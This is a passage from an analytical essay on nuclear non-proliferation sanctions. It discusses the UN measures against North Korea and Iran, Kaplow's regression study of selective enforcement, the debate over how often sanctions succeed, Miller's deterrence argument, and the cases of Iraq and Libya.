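| Long-range missile tests and sixth nuclear test, 2017 | Bans on coal, seafood and textile exports, limits on oil imports and an order to send North Korean workers home, adopted unanimously |
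| New long-range missile tests, 2022 | Russia and China vetoed further sanctions |

The UN Security Council imposed new sanctions after each of North Korea's nuclear tests, which are not known to have killed anyone, but none after its two attacks on South Korea, which killed fifty people. So the Council was responding to the capability. The United States responded to both the capability and an attack, citing the 2009 nuclear test and the *Cheonan* sinking in a sanctions order of August 2010.

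China's votes are the hardest part of this record to explain by threat. China is North Korea's treaty ally and main trading partner and had little reason to expect a North Korean attack, yet it voted for every one of these measures up to 2017. It probably feared that North Korea's tests would bring more American forces to the region and tempt Japan and South Korea to build nuclear weapons. China also softened several of the resolutions, and enforced them unevenly, to avoid bringing down the North Korean government.

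The sanctions did not ease when North Korea stopped testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles after November 2017. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019, its leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to close the main nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the most damaging sanctions were lifted. President Trump refused, partly because North Korea had other enrichment sites. We would expect him to refuse if the United States wanted the capability gone, but he might also have refused because he didn't trust Kim to keep his word.

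In its last resolution of 2017, the Council said it "will take action" to restrict North Korea's oil imports further if the country tested another missile of intercontinental range. Russia and China voted for the resolution. North Korea tested such missiles in 2022, and the United States proposed the oil cuts. Thirteen members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed them. The tests met the condition the Council had set in 2017, so a change in the rule cannot explain why Russia and China voted differently.

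In March 2024 Russia went further and vetoed the yearly renewal of the panel of experts that had monitored the sanctions since 2009. China abstained. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to come up for regular renewal, which would have let it end them with a veto. By then North Korea was sending Russia artillery shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine. UN sanctions forbid this trade, and the panel had been investigating it.

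That October the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the panel's work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The other ten members are all allies or close partners of the United States. The group that writes the reports is therefore much closer than the panel was to the coalition that the threat explanation predicts, but the sanctions it monitors are still the ones China and Russia helped to pass.

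### Why Russia and China changed course

North Korea's estimated arsenal grew over the same period. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had 10 to 20 warheads in 2017, and Kristensen and Korda estimate roughly 60 for 2026. If capability alone decided how hard states enforced sanctions, Russia should have wanted more monitoring in 2024 than in 2017. Iran is weaker evidence for the same point because the strikes make its present capability so uncertain.

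Relations among the senders and with the target seem to explain the change better, but bad relations between Russia and the West were not enough on their own. Russia was already under Western sanctions for seizing Crimea in 2014 when it endorsed the Iran deal in 2015, including a snapback it could not veto, and when it supported the harshest measures on North Korea in 2017. The full-scale war in Ukraine came later and left Russia needing weapons from the states it had helped to sanction.

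Russia's trade with Iran followed a similar course. In an editorial published by VOA, the US government accuses Russia of buying short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and of supplying it with attack helicopters in January 2026, both in breach of the restored UN resolutions. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said that Russia and China were vetoing monitors to "stifle reporting that implicates their own activities". She had an obvious interest in saying so, but the sequence of events in North Korea's case fits her account. Her account fits the 2022 veto less well, because North Korea is not known to have been arming Russia by then. General hostility to Washington may explain that vote, as may China's stated view that more sanctions would not help.

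Russia probably never expected a North Korean attack, so none of this means that it once feared North Korea and later stopped. In the decision rule, sanctions became more harmful to Russia's interests, while the danger it saw from the programme may have stayed the same. Whether a sender enforces a sanction can therefore depend on its alignment, even when fear of the target had little to do with imposing it.

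Good evidence still supports the proliferation explanation. The Council acted unanimously against North Korea for more than a decade, and governments with very different relations to North Korea agreed on what it had done wrong. Their resolutions still define the offence. Russia and China have not argued that Iran or North Korea may build nuclear weapons, and their 2025 proposal on Iran encouraged it to keep working with inspectors. Even Russia's objections to the snapback are about procedure and dates.

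The reply explains why the sanctions began better than why they continue. A single veto can block the repeal of a UN sanction, so the measures on North Korea would stay in force even if most of the Council had lost interest in them. The earlier agreement also involved bargaining. Russia may well have objected to Iran's enrichment on principle, but the United States also lifted sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter in May 2010, less than three weeks before Russia voted for the toughest sanctions on Iran.

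## Weighing the statistical evidence

Iran and North Korea are unusual states, so their histories don't show how often senders punish ordinary rivals or spare ordinary friends. In statistical studies, researchers try to answer that by listing the pairs of states in which one could have sanctioned the other, marking the pairs in which it did, and looking for what those pairs have in common.

Kaplow's study of selective enforcement is probably the most useful of these for comparing the two explanations. He mainly tested whether a state's treaty record affects how others treat it, but he also controlled for wars, alliances and the progress of each weapons programme. His results for those controls allow a rough comparison of threat and capability.

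### How Kaplow built his data

Each observation is a dyad-year, meaning one possible sender and one possible target in one year. The data run from 1957, when the IAEA opened for membership, to 2001. Kaplow kept only pairs in which the target had nuclear weapons or a programme to build them, which left 30,652 dyad-years. Senders threatened or imposed sanctions in about 0.6 per cent of them, or roughly 180. These cases involve only 11 target states, and ten governments responding to the same nuclear test count as ten observations.

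Kaplow took the sanctions from the TIES dataset, described in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014). It has 1,412 cases, and in 40 per cent of them the sender threatened sanctions but never imposed them. Its coders recorded what each dispute was about, and Kaplow used only the cases in which the sender wanted to "deny strategic materials" to the target. *EUSANCT Dataset* (Weber and Schneider, 2020), which describes a newer collection built partly on TIES, defines this category as stopping a state from strengthening itself by acquiring goods such as uranium, rocket technology or supercomputers. Kaplow's measure may therefore miss an aid cut meant to dissuade a government from seeking nuclear weapons, and may include an embargo on computers that had little to do with such weapons.

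The way Morgan and colleagues found their cases could also distort the comparison between friends and rivals. They began with keyword searches of newspapers and news digests, which probably turn up open quarrels more often than quiet pressure on allies. The American threats to South Korea in 1975, for example, were mostly private, and historians know about them from documents declassified later. Missing such cases would make friends look safer from sanctions than they were.

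Kaplow measured each state's support for non-proliferation by its membership of 22 nuclear agreements. He used an item response model, a method that political scientists use to place legislators on a scale from their votes, and treated each decision to join an agreement or stay out as a vote. The model estimates how much each agreement reveals about its members and gives every state a score for every year. Simply taking the share of available agreements that a state had joined would count an obscure regional protocol as equal to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would also give the same zero to a state that had declined the only agreement open to it and a state that had declined all seven open to it.

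The average score rose from about 0.25 in 1960 to 2.10 in 2010. The United States fell from 27th place in 1990 to 111th in 2010 because its score barely changed while other states kept joining agreements. A high score therefore does not simply reflect closeness to the United States.

### From a coefficient to an odds ratio

Kaplow analysed the data with logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic of a pair changes the odds of sanctions. The basic equation is

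log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where

- p is the chance of sanctions in a given dyad-year
- p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a chance of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25
- each x is a characteristic, such as whether the two states are fighting (1 for yes, 0 for no)
- each b is the coefficient that the method estimates for that characteristic
- a is a constant.

If x₁ rises by one, the logarithm of the odds rises by b₁, so the odds are multiplied by e to the power b₁, where e is about 2.718. This multiplier is the odds ratio. A coefficient of zero gives an odds ratio of 1, which means no effect.

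Kaplow's Model 3 uses the treaty score and includes these four results:

- Open conflict between the two states has a coefficient of 1.001, which multiplies the odds of sanctions by 2.7.
- The target's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a coefficient of 2.068, which multiplies them by 7.9.
- Each year that the target's programme has been running has a coefficient of 0.150. Ten more years add 1.5, which multiplies the odds by 4.5.
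- UN voting affinity, a measure of how similarly two states vote in the General Assembly, has a coefficient of -0.511. One more unit multiplies the odds by 0.6, a cut of 40 per cent.

Each figure compares pairs that are alike on all the other measures. A large odds ratio can still leave sanctions unlikely. For example, if a pair starts with a 0.6 per cent chance of sanctions in a year, open conflict raises that chance to about 1.6 per cent.

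The ratios also depend on the units, so ranking them by size would be misleading. One more programme year multiplies the odds by 1.16, while twenty more would multiply them by 20. Voting affinity usually runs from -1 to 1, so moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement is a two-unit change, which multiplies the odds by 0.36.

Some of these estimates are much less certain than others. A range of about two standard errors either side of the estimate would contain the true value in 95 per cent of similar samples. For open conflict the range is 1.07 to 6.9, so the effect on sanctions could be considerable or close to nothing. For treaty membership it is 4.9 to 12.7.

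### Sorting the measures

The table groups the main measures by the explanation they bear on. The last column comes from Model 7, in which Kaplow applied the same measures to military attacks on nuclear programmes. "Uncertain" means the 95 per cent range includes the possibility of no effect.

| Measure | What it mainly reflects | Odds of sanctions multiplied by | Odds of an attack, made or considered, multiplied by |
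|---|---|---|---|
| Open conflict between the two | Threat | 2.7 | 104 |
| One more unit of UN voting affinity | Threat (lower when affinity is higher) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Target belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Rule breach | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| Ten more years of the programme | Capability | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Target already has nuclear weapons | Capability | 7.7 | 6.9 (uncertain) |
| One more step on a seven-point index of nuclear capacity | Capability | 1.1 (uncertain) | 1.2 (uncertain) |
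| One more point on the treaty score | Ambiguous | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shared border | Ambiguous | 3.6 | 16 |
| Target has a nuclear-armed ally | Ambiguous | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Both are democracies | Ambiguous | 6.3 | 0.8 (uncertain) |

The treaty score is ambiguous because senders may be lenient towards a state with a good record for reasons other than trust. Proximity is ambiguous too, because a neighbour's bomb is easier to fire at the sender, but an accident with it is also more likely to reach the sender. Having a nuclear-armed ally may reassure senders that the target will behave, or may make them afraid to offend the ally.

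Even open conflict measures more than fear. States that are fighting each other usually have little trade left to lose, so sanctions also cost them less (a lower C in the decision rule).

How far threat outweighs capability therefore depends on how the ambiguous measures are classified. A pair of states in open conflict, with a voting affinity one unit lower than another pair's, has odds of sanctions about 4.5 times as high. If the two states also share a border and the target has no nuclear-armed ally, the odds are about 27 times as high. For capability, a target with nuclear weapons and ten more years of work on its programme faces odds about 35 times as high as a target with neither. Among states that already have a programme, its progress therefore seems to matter to senders at least as much as hostility does.

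Nine of the eighteen states that sought the bomb outside the five recognised powers did so while belonging to the treaty. The result for treaty membership may be weaker evidence that senders punish such broken promises than the figure of 7.9 suggests. That figure compares a member and a non-member with the same overall treaty score, even though joining the treaty normally raises the score. When Kaplow replaced the score with the simple share of agreements joined, the multiplier fell to 4.2. In Model 3, a member needs a score about four points higher than a non-member's to face the same odds.

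Membership may also be partly a proxy for the year, since no state could belong to the treaty before it opened in 1968, and American policy became stricter after India's test in 1974. Kaplow controls for the age of each programme and the time since the last sanctions in each pair, but he doesn't list a control for the year.

Kaplow's test of his model's predictions gives another reason for caution. Sanctions are so rare that a model that never predicted them would be right 99.4 per cent of the time, so he looked only at the cases in which his model predicted sanctions. He fitted it to two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. With the treaty score included, 63 per cent of its predictions of sanctions were correct, about 13 percentage points more than without any treaty information. Treaty membership alone made the predictions worse. The wider record of agreements probably predicts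 senders' behaviour better than whether the target broke this particular treaty.

The result for democracies shows how much a single episode can matter. Kaplow finds that pairs of democracies had higher odds of sanctions, mainly because many democracies threatened India and Pakistan after the 1998 tests. The effect disappears when he removes those two countries. *Regime type and US response to nuclear weapons programs* (Shymanska 2018) presents India, Pakistan and Israel as democratic allies that escaped pressure, in contrast to Iran, Iraq and Libya. That contrast fits Israel well, but it leaves out the sanctions the United States imposed on Pakistan in 1990 and on both India and Pakistan in 1998.

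### Why force looks different

Model 7 covers 29,493 dyad-years. An attack was made or seriously considered in about 0.1 per cent of them, across 15 pairs of states. Open conflict has a coefficient of 4.646, which multiplies the odds by about 104. That would raise a pair's chance from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

The estimate is rough because there are so few cases, and its 95 per cent range runs from 14 to over 700. Even the bottom of that range is twice the top of the range for sanctions. The estimates for the capability measures are about the same in both models. Hostility therefore matters far more in decisions about force than in decisions about sanctions, while the age of the programme seems to matter about equally in both.

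This makes sense, because bombing another country's reactor may start a war, and few governments would risk that over a danger they consider general. They can refuse an export or cut off credit at much lower risk, and they can do it to a friend. Kaplow also notes very little overlap between the pairs of states in which one threatened sanctions and those in which one considered an attack. His figures fit Bélanger's argument that the United States reserves preventive attacks for adversaries, although the figures also cover many other countries.

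The attack data come from Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, who collected all the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They counted an attack as seriously considered if, for example, a leader authorised one, asked another country to help, or argued for one in private. They found that three things made attacks more likely:

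- a history of violent conflict between the two states
- a highly autocratic government in the state with the nuclear programme
- different foreign policy interests.

All three factors concern the target's character or its relations with the attacker, not how advanced its programme is. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* illustrates the first by contrasting Israel's treatment of Iraq and Algeria. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Israel bombed its Osiraq reactor in 1981. The reactor came from France and was under international inspection, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would have used it to build bombs and destroy Israel. Algeria may also have wanted nuclear weapons, and it was one of the last countries in the region to consider normal relations with Israel. Yet Israel left Algeria's reactors alone, partly, Fuhrmann argues,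 because the two countries had not fought a major war.

The comparison between Algeria and Iraq is imperfect. Algeria also had bad relations with Israel, having given some support to the Arab side in 1967 and 1973, and it was less dangerous and harder to bomb than Iraq because it is much farther away. Syria is a closer comparison because the facility was the same and only the possible attacker differed. In 2007 Israel asked George W. Bush to bomb the reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because he expected "severe blowback". Israel, which had fought several wars with Syria, then bombed the reactor alone.

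Bush's reason also conflicts with Fuhrmann and Kreps's conclusion that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of condemnation deters states from attacking. But Fuhrmann himself reports that Indian officials gave up a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because they feared condemnation, and that American officials thought the consequences of attacking China and North Korea would be too severe. Such fears may have prevented some attacks without producing a clear pattern in a small sample.

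The multiplier of 104 probably also exaggerates how much hostility drives decisions to stop a bomb programme. Several attacks took place during wars that started for other reasons. Iran attacked Osiraq in 1980, days after Iraq invaded. Iraq's raids on the Iranian power plant at Bushehr were part of a campaign against economic targets, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites during the 1991 Gulf War. States at war bomb many kinds of facility, so some of these attacks would have happened even if nobody had been concerned about nuclear weapons. The Israeli raids of 1981 and 2007 and the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence, because the attackers chose those targets to stop a nuclear programme.

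### What a sample of nuclear programmes cannot show

All the targets in Kaplow's data had a programme or a weapon, so he can study which of these states faced sanctions, but not whether having a programme made sanctions more likely. The table illustrates the problem with invented figures for the yearly chance of sanctions in two imaginary worlds.

| | Rival with a programme | Friend with a programme | Rival without one | Friend without one |
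|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 3% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| World B | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

In World A, the programme makes no difference and senders sanction rivals more often. In World B, the programme makes sanctions about thirty times as likely for both friends and rivals. A researcher who sees only the first two columns would get the same results in both worlds and might conclude that hostility drove the sanctions. Testing the earlier prediction about rivals that do not pursue the capability would distinguish the two worlds, but Kaplow's sample contains no such states.

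Studies that do include states without programmes suggest that pursuit itself leads to conflict, although they do not measure sanctions. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises. Sobek, Foster and Robison also link programmes to the start of armed conflict. They argue that a programme threatens to change the balance of power, which gives other states a reason to settle old disputes by force before the programme is finished.

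If they are right, the programmes may have caused some of the open conflict in Kaplow's data. Holding conflict constant would then attribute part of a programme's effect on sanctions to hostility. Conflict could also lead states to start programmes, since a state with dangerous enemies has more reason to want a bomb.

Miller's work on deterrence suggests that few governments that depended heavily on the United States started programmes after the late 1970s, so the later cases in the sample are mainly isolated states that had less to lose. The comparison between friends and rivals therefore depends heavily on older cases.

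It is also hard to tell whether treaty records themselves affect sanctions or only reflect how friendly two states are. In another version of the model, each extra point of difference between two states' treaty scores multiplies the odds of sanctions by 2.4. Kaplow thinks that states with similar records see each other as less threatening. But states already on good terms may also join the same agreements, and their friendship would explain both the similar records and the lack of sanctions. He tries to rule this out by controlling for UN voting, and the treaty effect remains. However, UN votes are a crude measure of friendship, since many concern matters that neither state cares about much.

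CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a similar difficulty in judging whether the treaty prevents proliferation. A state may join because it never planned to build a bomb, or it may give up its plans because it joined, and the data look the same either way. The small number of cases also makes any finding less reliable. Kaplow's results held up when he dropped the five recognised nuclear powers, but that check doesn't show why a state joined a treaty.

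### Testing the results on newer sanctions

Kaplow's data end in 2001, five years before the UN's main sanctions on Iran and North Korea began. He reached the same main conclusion about treaty records in *Enforcement* (2022), a chapter of his book *Signing Away the Bomb*. It would be useful to know whether his other results also hold for later cases, especially the small effect of open conflict on sanctions.

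TIES can't settle this because *TIES 4.0*, released by Morgan, Bapat and colleagues, ends in 2005. Weber and Schneider's dataset covers 326 threats and sanctions by the United States, the European Union and the UN from 1989 to 2015. It therefore includes the UN sanctions on both countries up to the Iran deal, but it leaves out most other senders. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's codebook (2019), which covers UN sanctions, includes how many months the Security Council took to act after it first noted a situation and whether the situation directly affected a permanent member. A researcher could use these two measures to check whether the Council acts faster when a permanent member is directly affected.

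Researchers running a new test would also have to decide who counts as the sender of a UN sanction. If the UN counts as one sender, ten years of unanimous votes against North Korea add only a handful of observations. Counting every state that must obey the sanctions would add thousands, nearly all from governments that are not hostile to North Korea, so hostility would seem to matter much less. A reasonable compromise would be to count only the Council members that voted in favour, because each of them could have refused. China would then count as a sender against its own ally until 2017.

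## Judging whether the sanctions worked

Governments that impose sanctions may hope to stop a programme, slow it down, deter other states from starting one, uphold a rule or satisfy voters at home. Each aim has to be judged on different evidence, and the same sanctions can achieve one aim and fail at another. Two decades of on-and-off American sanctions did not stop Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, but they may still have slowed its programme or deterred other states.

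| Aim | What would count as success | American sanctions on Pakistan, 1977–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the programme | Pakistan gives up work on a bomb | Failed |
| Slow it down | The bomb arrives later than it otherwise would have | Probably some delay: France cancelled a reprocessing plant under American pressure, but Pakistan enriched uranium instead |
| Deter others | Similar states decide not to start | Mixed: the aid cuts showed that the new trigger laws had force, but the 1981 exemption showed that a useful state could escape them |
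| Uphold the rule | Other governments go on treating a new bomb as unacceptable | Weak: American aid flowed while Pakistan enriched uranium |
| Satisfy voters | Critics at home stop demanding action | Probably succeeded for a time |

The last verdict draws on the historian Jayita Sarkar, who argues in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues that the sanctions laws of the 1970s calmed critics in Congress but did little else.

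Slowing a programme is the hardest aim to assess, because one has to estimate when the state would have had a bomb without the sanctions. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that delay can be valuable even when sanctions do not end a programme, because it leaves time for a new leader to take over, for the state's security to improve or for other countries to offer something in return. Jacob (2023), who compared Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, distinguishes between sanctions that limit a programme's resources and those that change a government's motives. The difference matters because a programme that has only run short of parts may recover once trade resumes.

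The decision rule leaves out the deterrence of other states because it counts only how far sanctions reduce the target's own chance of success (r). A sender may gain from punishing a state it cannot stop if other states notice and hold back. Anyone who judged that sender only by the effect on the target would think it stubborn or vindictive.

### Why estimates of success differ so much

The best-known estimate of how often sanctions work comes from the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They studied 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 as successes, or about 35 per cent. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. A case was a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. A partial result to which sanctions made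 a modest contribution scores 3 × 3, which is just high enough to count as a success.

In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, about 4 per cent of the 115 cases. He attributed 18 of the others to military force, found no real concession by the target in eight, classed six as trade disputes, and considered the evidence in the remaining three unclear.

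Pape asked whether sanctions can achieve major political goals in place of war, so he gave them no credit when force could explain the result, as with the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War. Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether sanctions had helped, and Elliott replied to Pape that governments rarely use them on their own. Pape's figure is therefore more relevant to a government choosing between sanctions and war, and the higher figure from Hufbauer's team to one deciding whether to add sanctions to its other efforts, although the team's scoring is generous.

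The size of the demand matters too, and giving up a nuclear bomb is a very large concession. In their 2007 edition, Hufbauer and his colleagues again found an overall success rate of about a third. Sanctions succeeded in about half of the cases where senders wanted something modest, and in about 30 per cent of those where they wanted to weaken the target's military or change a major policy.

Both counts probably miss most of the cases in which a threat was enough. Nooruddin (2002) points out in *Modeling Selection Bias in Sanctions Efficacy* that Hufbauer and his colleagues' definition includes threats. But a government that quietly drops its plans leaves little for researchers to find, so imposed sanctions are an unrepresentative sample.

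### Miller's argument about deterrence

Nicholas Miller applies this idea to nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*. His argument has five steps:

1. Before the late 1970s, a government thinking about a bomb had little reason to expect American sanctions.
2. From 1976, Congress passed trigger laws and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly, so the threat became credible.
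3. States that depended on the United States had the most to lose, and they stopped starting programmes.
4. States that depended on it very little had less to lose, and some of them still started programmes.
5. American sanctions therefore fell mainly on the states least likely to give in, and most of those sanctions failed.

A simple rule for the target shows how this works. Suppose a government starts a programme when

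V > q × L

where

- V is what the bomb is worth to it
- q is the chance it sees of facing sanctions if it starts
- L is what the sanctions would cost it.

Suppose two states each value a program at V = 20. Sanctions would make the state that depends on the sender lose 60 and the isolated state lose 10. If the probability of sanctions, q, is 0.1, the expected losses are 6 and 1, so both states start the program. If trigger laws raise q to 0.8, the expected losses are 48 and 8, so only the isolated state starts. It has already accepted the likely loss, so it has little reason to stop when the sanctions arrive.

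Imposed sanctions can still work if the target has miscalculated. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Matthew Fuhrmann explains that Miller expects this in two situations. A state may have started its program before the threat of sanctions was credible, as South Korea and Taiwan did, or the sanctions may hurt more than the state expected, as when many countries joined in sanctioning Iraq and Iran.

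Miller tested the argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He measured a state's dependence on the United States by their trade, the economic and military aid it received and the American troops on its territory. He compared the link between dependence and the pursuit of nuclear weapons before and after the policy change. After the change, more dependent states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The pattern held when he controlled for membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also reduced the odds. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concludes that deterrence accounts for much of the worldwide decline in new programmes.

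According to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only Iran and Iraq did so afterwards. The data in his 2017 article add Syria, with a start date of 2000. Syria depended little on the United States, so it fits his argument, but with so few states, one or two different judgements about who was seeking a bomb could change the pattern.

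American sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases, or 14 per cent, once a nuclear programme was under way. If we treat those cases as a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 33 per cent, so the figure is weak evidence that nuclear sanctions do worse than other kinds.

### How deterrence distorts the picture of motive

Here is an invented example. Twenty governments want a bomb, and the sender threatens to sanction every one that starts a programme.

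| | Dependent on the sender | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want a bomb | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Never start, because of the threat | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Start and face sanctions | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Stop after sanctions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry on | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The policy prevented or ended 12 of the 20 programmes (60 per cent), but a researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would find one success in nine (11 per cent).

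This sender punishes every programme it finds, but the same table could mislead a reader about the sender's motive. Eight of the nine sanctioned states do not depend on the sender, and such states are often its rivals, so the reader might conclude that it punishes rivals because it fears them.

Now suppose that another sender does spare its friends. All 12 dependent states start programmes and keep them, and the sender sanctions only the other eight. Its list of sanctioned states is almost the same as the first sender's, but 12 friendly states now have programmes and face no penalty. Counting the friendly programmes each sender tolerates is therefore a better way to tell the two apart than comparing their lists of targets.

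By that test, the American record since the late 1970s looks more like the first sender's. In his reply to the roundtable, Miller says no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since then. Israel and Pakistan, the main friendly states that escaped punishment for long periods, had started earlier. But the lack of new programmes among allies is evidence about American motives only if those allies held back because they expected sanctions, and they may have had other reasons.

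### Other reasons for restraint

The most obvious alternative to the sanctions explanation is that allies did not need a bomb because the United States protected them. Gartzke and Kroenig report a 2014 finding by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber that security guarantees reduce a state's incentive to build nuclear weapons. Miller's measure of dependence cannot fully separate the effect of protection from fear of sanctions, because American troops make a country feel safe and are also something it could lose.

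Bell and his co-authors point out that American alliances may also threaten the adversaries they are aimed at, which would give those adversaries more reason to want a bomb. Protection alone could then explain the whole pattern, because allies would feel safe enough to do without nuclear weapons while rivals would feel less safe.

Miller's best reply concerns timing, since American guarantees existed long before 1976 and South Korea and Taiwan started programmes in spite of them. Both gave way under American threats. South Korea is a weaker example, though, because American troops were leaving when it started, so doubts about protection could explain its decision. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) argues that American coercion of allies has mattered less than many analysts assume, but it also finds that once an ally has started a programme, its economic or technological reliance on the United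 States is the most effective means of stopping the programme, which supports part of Miller's case.

The 1970s also brought the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which followed a few years later. Miller argues that the treaty was not enough on its own, because Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. He also doubts that export controls explain the pattern, because they should have held back states outside the American camp too. The suppliers' group included the Soviet Union and the main European exporters.

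In the same roundtable, Julia Macdonald raises a problem that is harder to answer. Miller often infers from a government's compliance that the threat was credible, but a government can comply for domestic reasons, or defy a threat it fully believes. Miller agrees that more records from inside the target governments would help.

Some such records exist for Taiwan. In 1977 its officials met to discuss American demands over the nuclear programme. According to a study cited in Miller's 2017 article, most said Taiwan had to accept the demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

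### Nuclear power as a source of leverage

Fuel is useful evidence because, unlike troops, it gives a country something to lose without protecting it from attack. Sweden is a clearer case than Taiwan because it was neutral and had no American guarantee. It set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. But the heavy water for its reactors came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of their agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense, and that fuel would have to come from the United States, with inspections. Miller thinks this dependence was a significant reason, among several, that Sweden gave up the idea of a bomb. Sweden did so before the trigger laws existed, so dependence can evidently restrain a state without them.

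Miller found little sign in data for 1954 to 2000 that states with nuclear power reactors seek bombs more often, even though reactors give a state more of the skills and materials to build one. The yearly chance of starting a weapons programme was 0.17 per cent in countries with a working power reactor and 0.25 per cent in those without one. When he also counted reactors under construction, the chance was higher in countries with reactors, at 0.51 per cent against 0.20 per cent, but most of that gap disappeared once he allowed for wealth and industrial capacity.

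He suggests that two political effects cancel out the technical advantage. A reactor programme attracts foreign spies and inspectors, which raises q, and it relies on foreign fuel and parts, which raises L. American intelligence underestimated a weapons programme in 14.8 per cent of its assessments when the country had reactors working or under construction, against 51.5 per cent when the country had none. It also overestimated programmes more often in countries with reactors, so the extra attention didn't make its assessments much more accurate.

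States with reactors also faced more sanctions. Between 1945 and 2000, states pursuing a bomb were under US non-proliferation sanctions in 29 per cent of the years when they had a reactor programme and 8.9 per cent of the years when they did not. The difference remained when Miller accounted for whether the state was an ally or an adversary and for the change in policy after 1976.

Fear of enemies can't easily explain the higher rate, because Miller classes only Iran as an adversary among the nine states that pursued a bomb while they had reactors in those years. But the United States had more to withhold from states that bought American fuel and equipment. It had little trade left to cut when China began work on a bomb, for example, because it had embargoed trade with China in 1950 over the Korean War.

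### Iraq: disarmament and its cost

Iraq may have been only a few years from a crude nuclear weapon when the Gulf War began. Inspectors dismantled the programme after Iraq's defeat in 1991, and American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no sign that it had restarted. They concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted above all to get the sanctions lifted, and that he hoped to resume weapons work later.

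The sanctions were only partly responsible for disarmament. The war gave inspectors access they would never have had otherwise, though Miller notes that the war was not mainly about nuclear weapons. The embargo then deprived the government of oil money and gave it a reason to tolerate inspectors. George Lopez and David Cortright, who study sanctions, argued in 2004 that this combination had worked. They seem to be right if the aim was to stop the programme, although American and British leaders did not believe at the time that it had stopped and invaded partly for that reason.

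The sanctions severely harmed Iraqi civilians, but researchers disagree about how many died. A 1995 survey in Baghdad led to a widely repeated estimate of more than half a million child deaths. One of the survey's researchers later went back to families from the survey and found far fewer deaths. In 1999 UNICEF published a much larger survey, carried out with the Iraqi government. It estimated that deaths before the age of five in the centre and south rose from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that about 500,000 fewer children would have died if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

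Later surveys contradict the 1999 results, which showed a rise in child deaths under the embargo. After the Iraqi government fell, researchers asked women in several large household surveys about their children's births and deaths, and found no comparable rise in the 1990s. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in a 2017 review that the government had manipulated the 1999 results. It had a clear motive, since reports of dying children were its best argument against the embargo.

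The later surveys are more convincing because several of them agree and the Iraqi government, which wanted the sanctions lifted, was not involved in them. An assessment of the embargo should therefore not rely on the figure of 500,000. The harm was still substantial. Incomes collapsed, many families depended on government rations, and Iraq struggled to repair the power and water systems that bombing had damaged in 1991. The government made matters worse by refusing until 1996 to accept UN terms for selling oil to buy food.

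The sanctions on Iraq were more effective at disarming it than their reputation suggests, but it is much harder to show that they needed to be so broad. A ban on weapons and related equipment, together with control of Iraq's oil income, might have achieved most of the same result with less harm to civilians.

### Libya: a reversal with several causes

In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British teams removed its centrifuge equipment and bomb designs within months. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004.

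The sanctions plausibly played a role. The United States had banned nearly all trade with Libya in 1986. The UN added its own sanctions in 1992, after Libya refused to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya's oil industry needed foreign equipment and investment. In secret talks in 1999, Libyan officials offered to discuss their chemical weapons. That was four years before the United States invaded Iraq, so fear of invasion cannot explain the first offer.

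The invasion of Iraq may explain the timing of Libya's final decision to give up its weapons programme. Libya approached Britain and the United States about its weapons in March 2003, as the invasion was about to begin. In October the two countries intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made the programme harder to deny. Libya also had less to give up than the announcement of its decision suggested, because it had never assembled most of its centrifuges.

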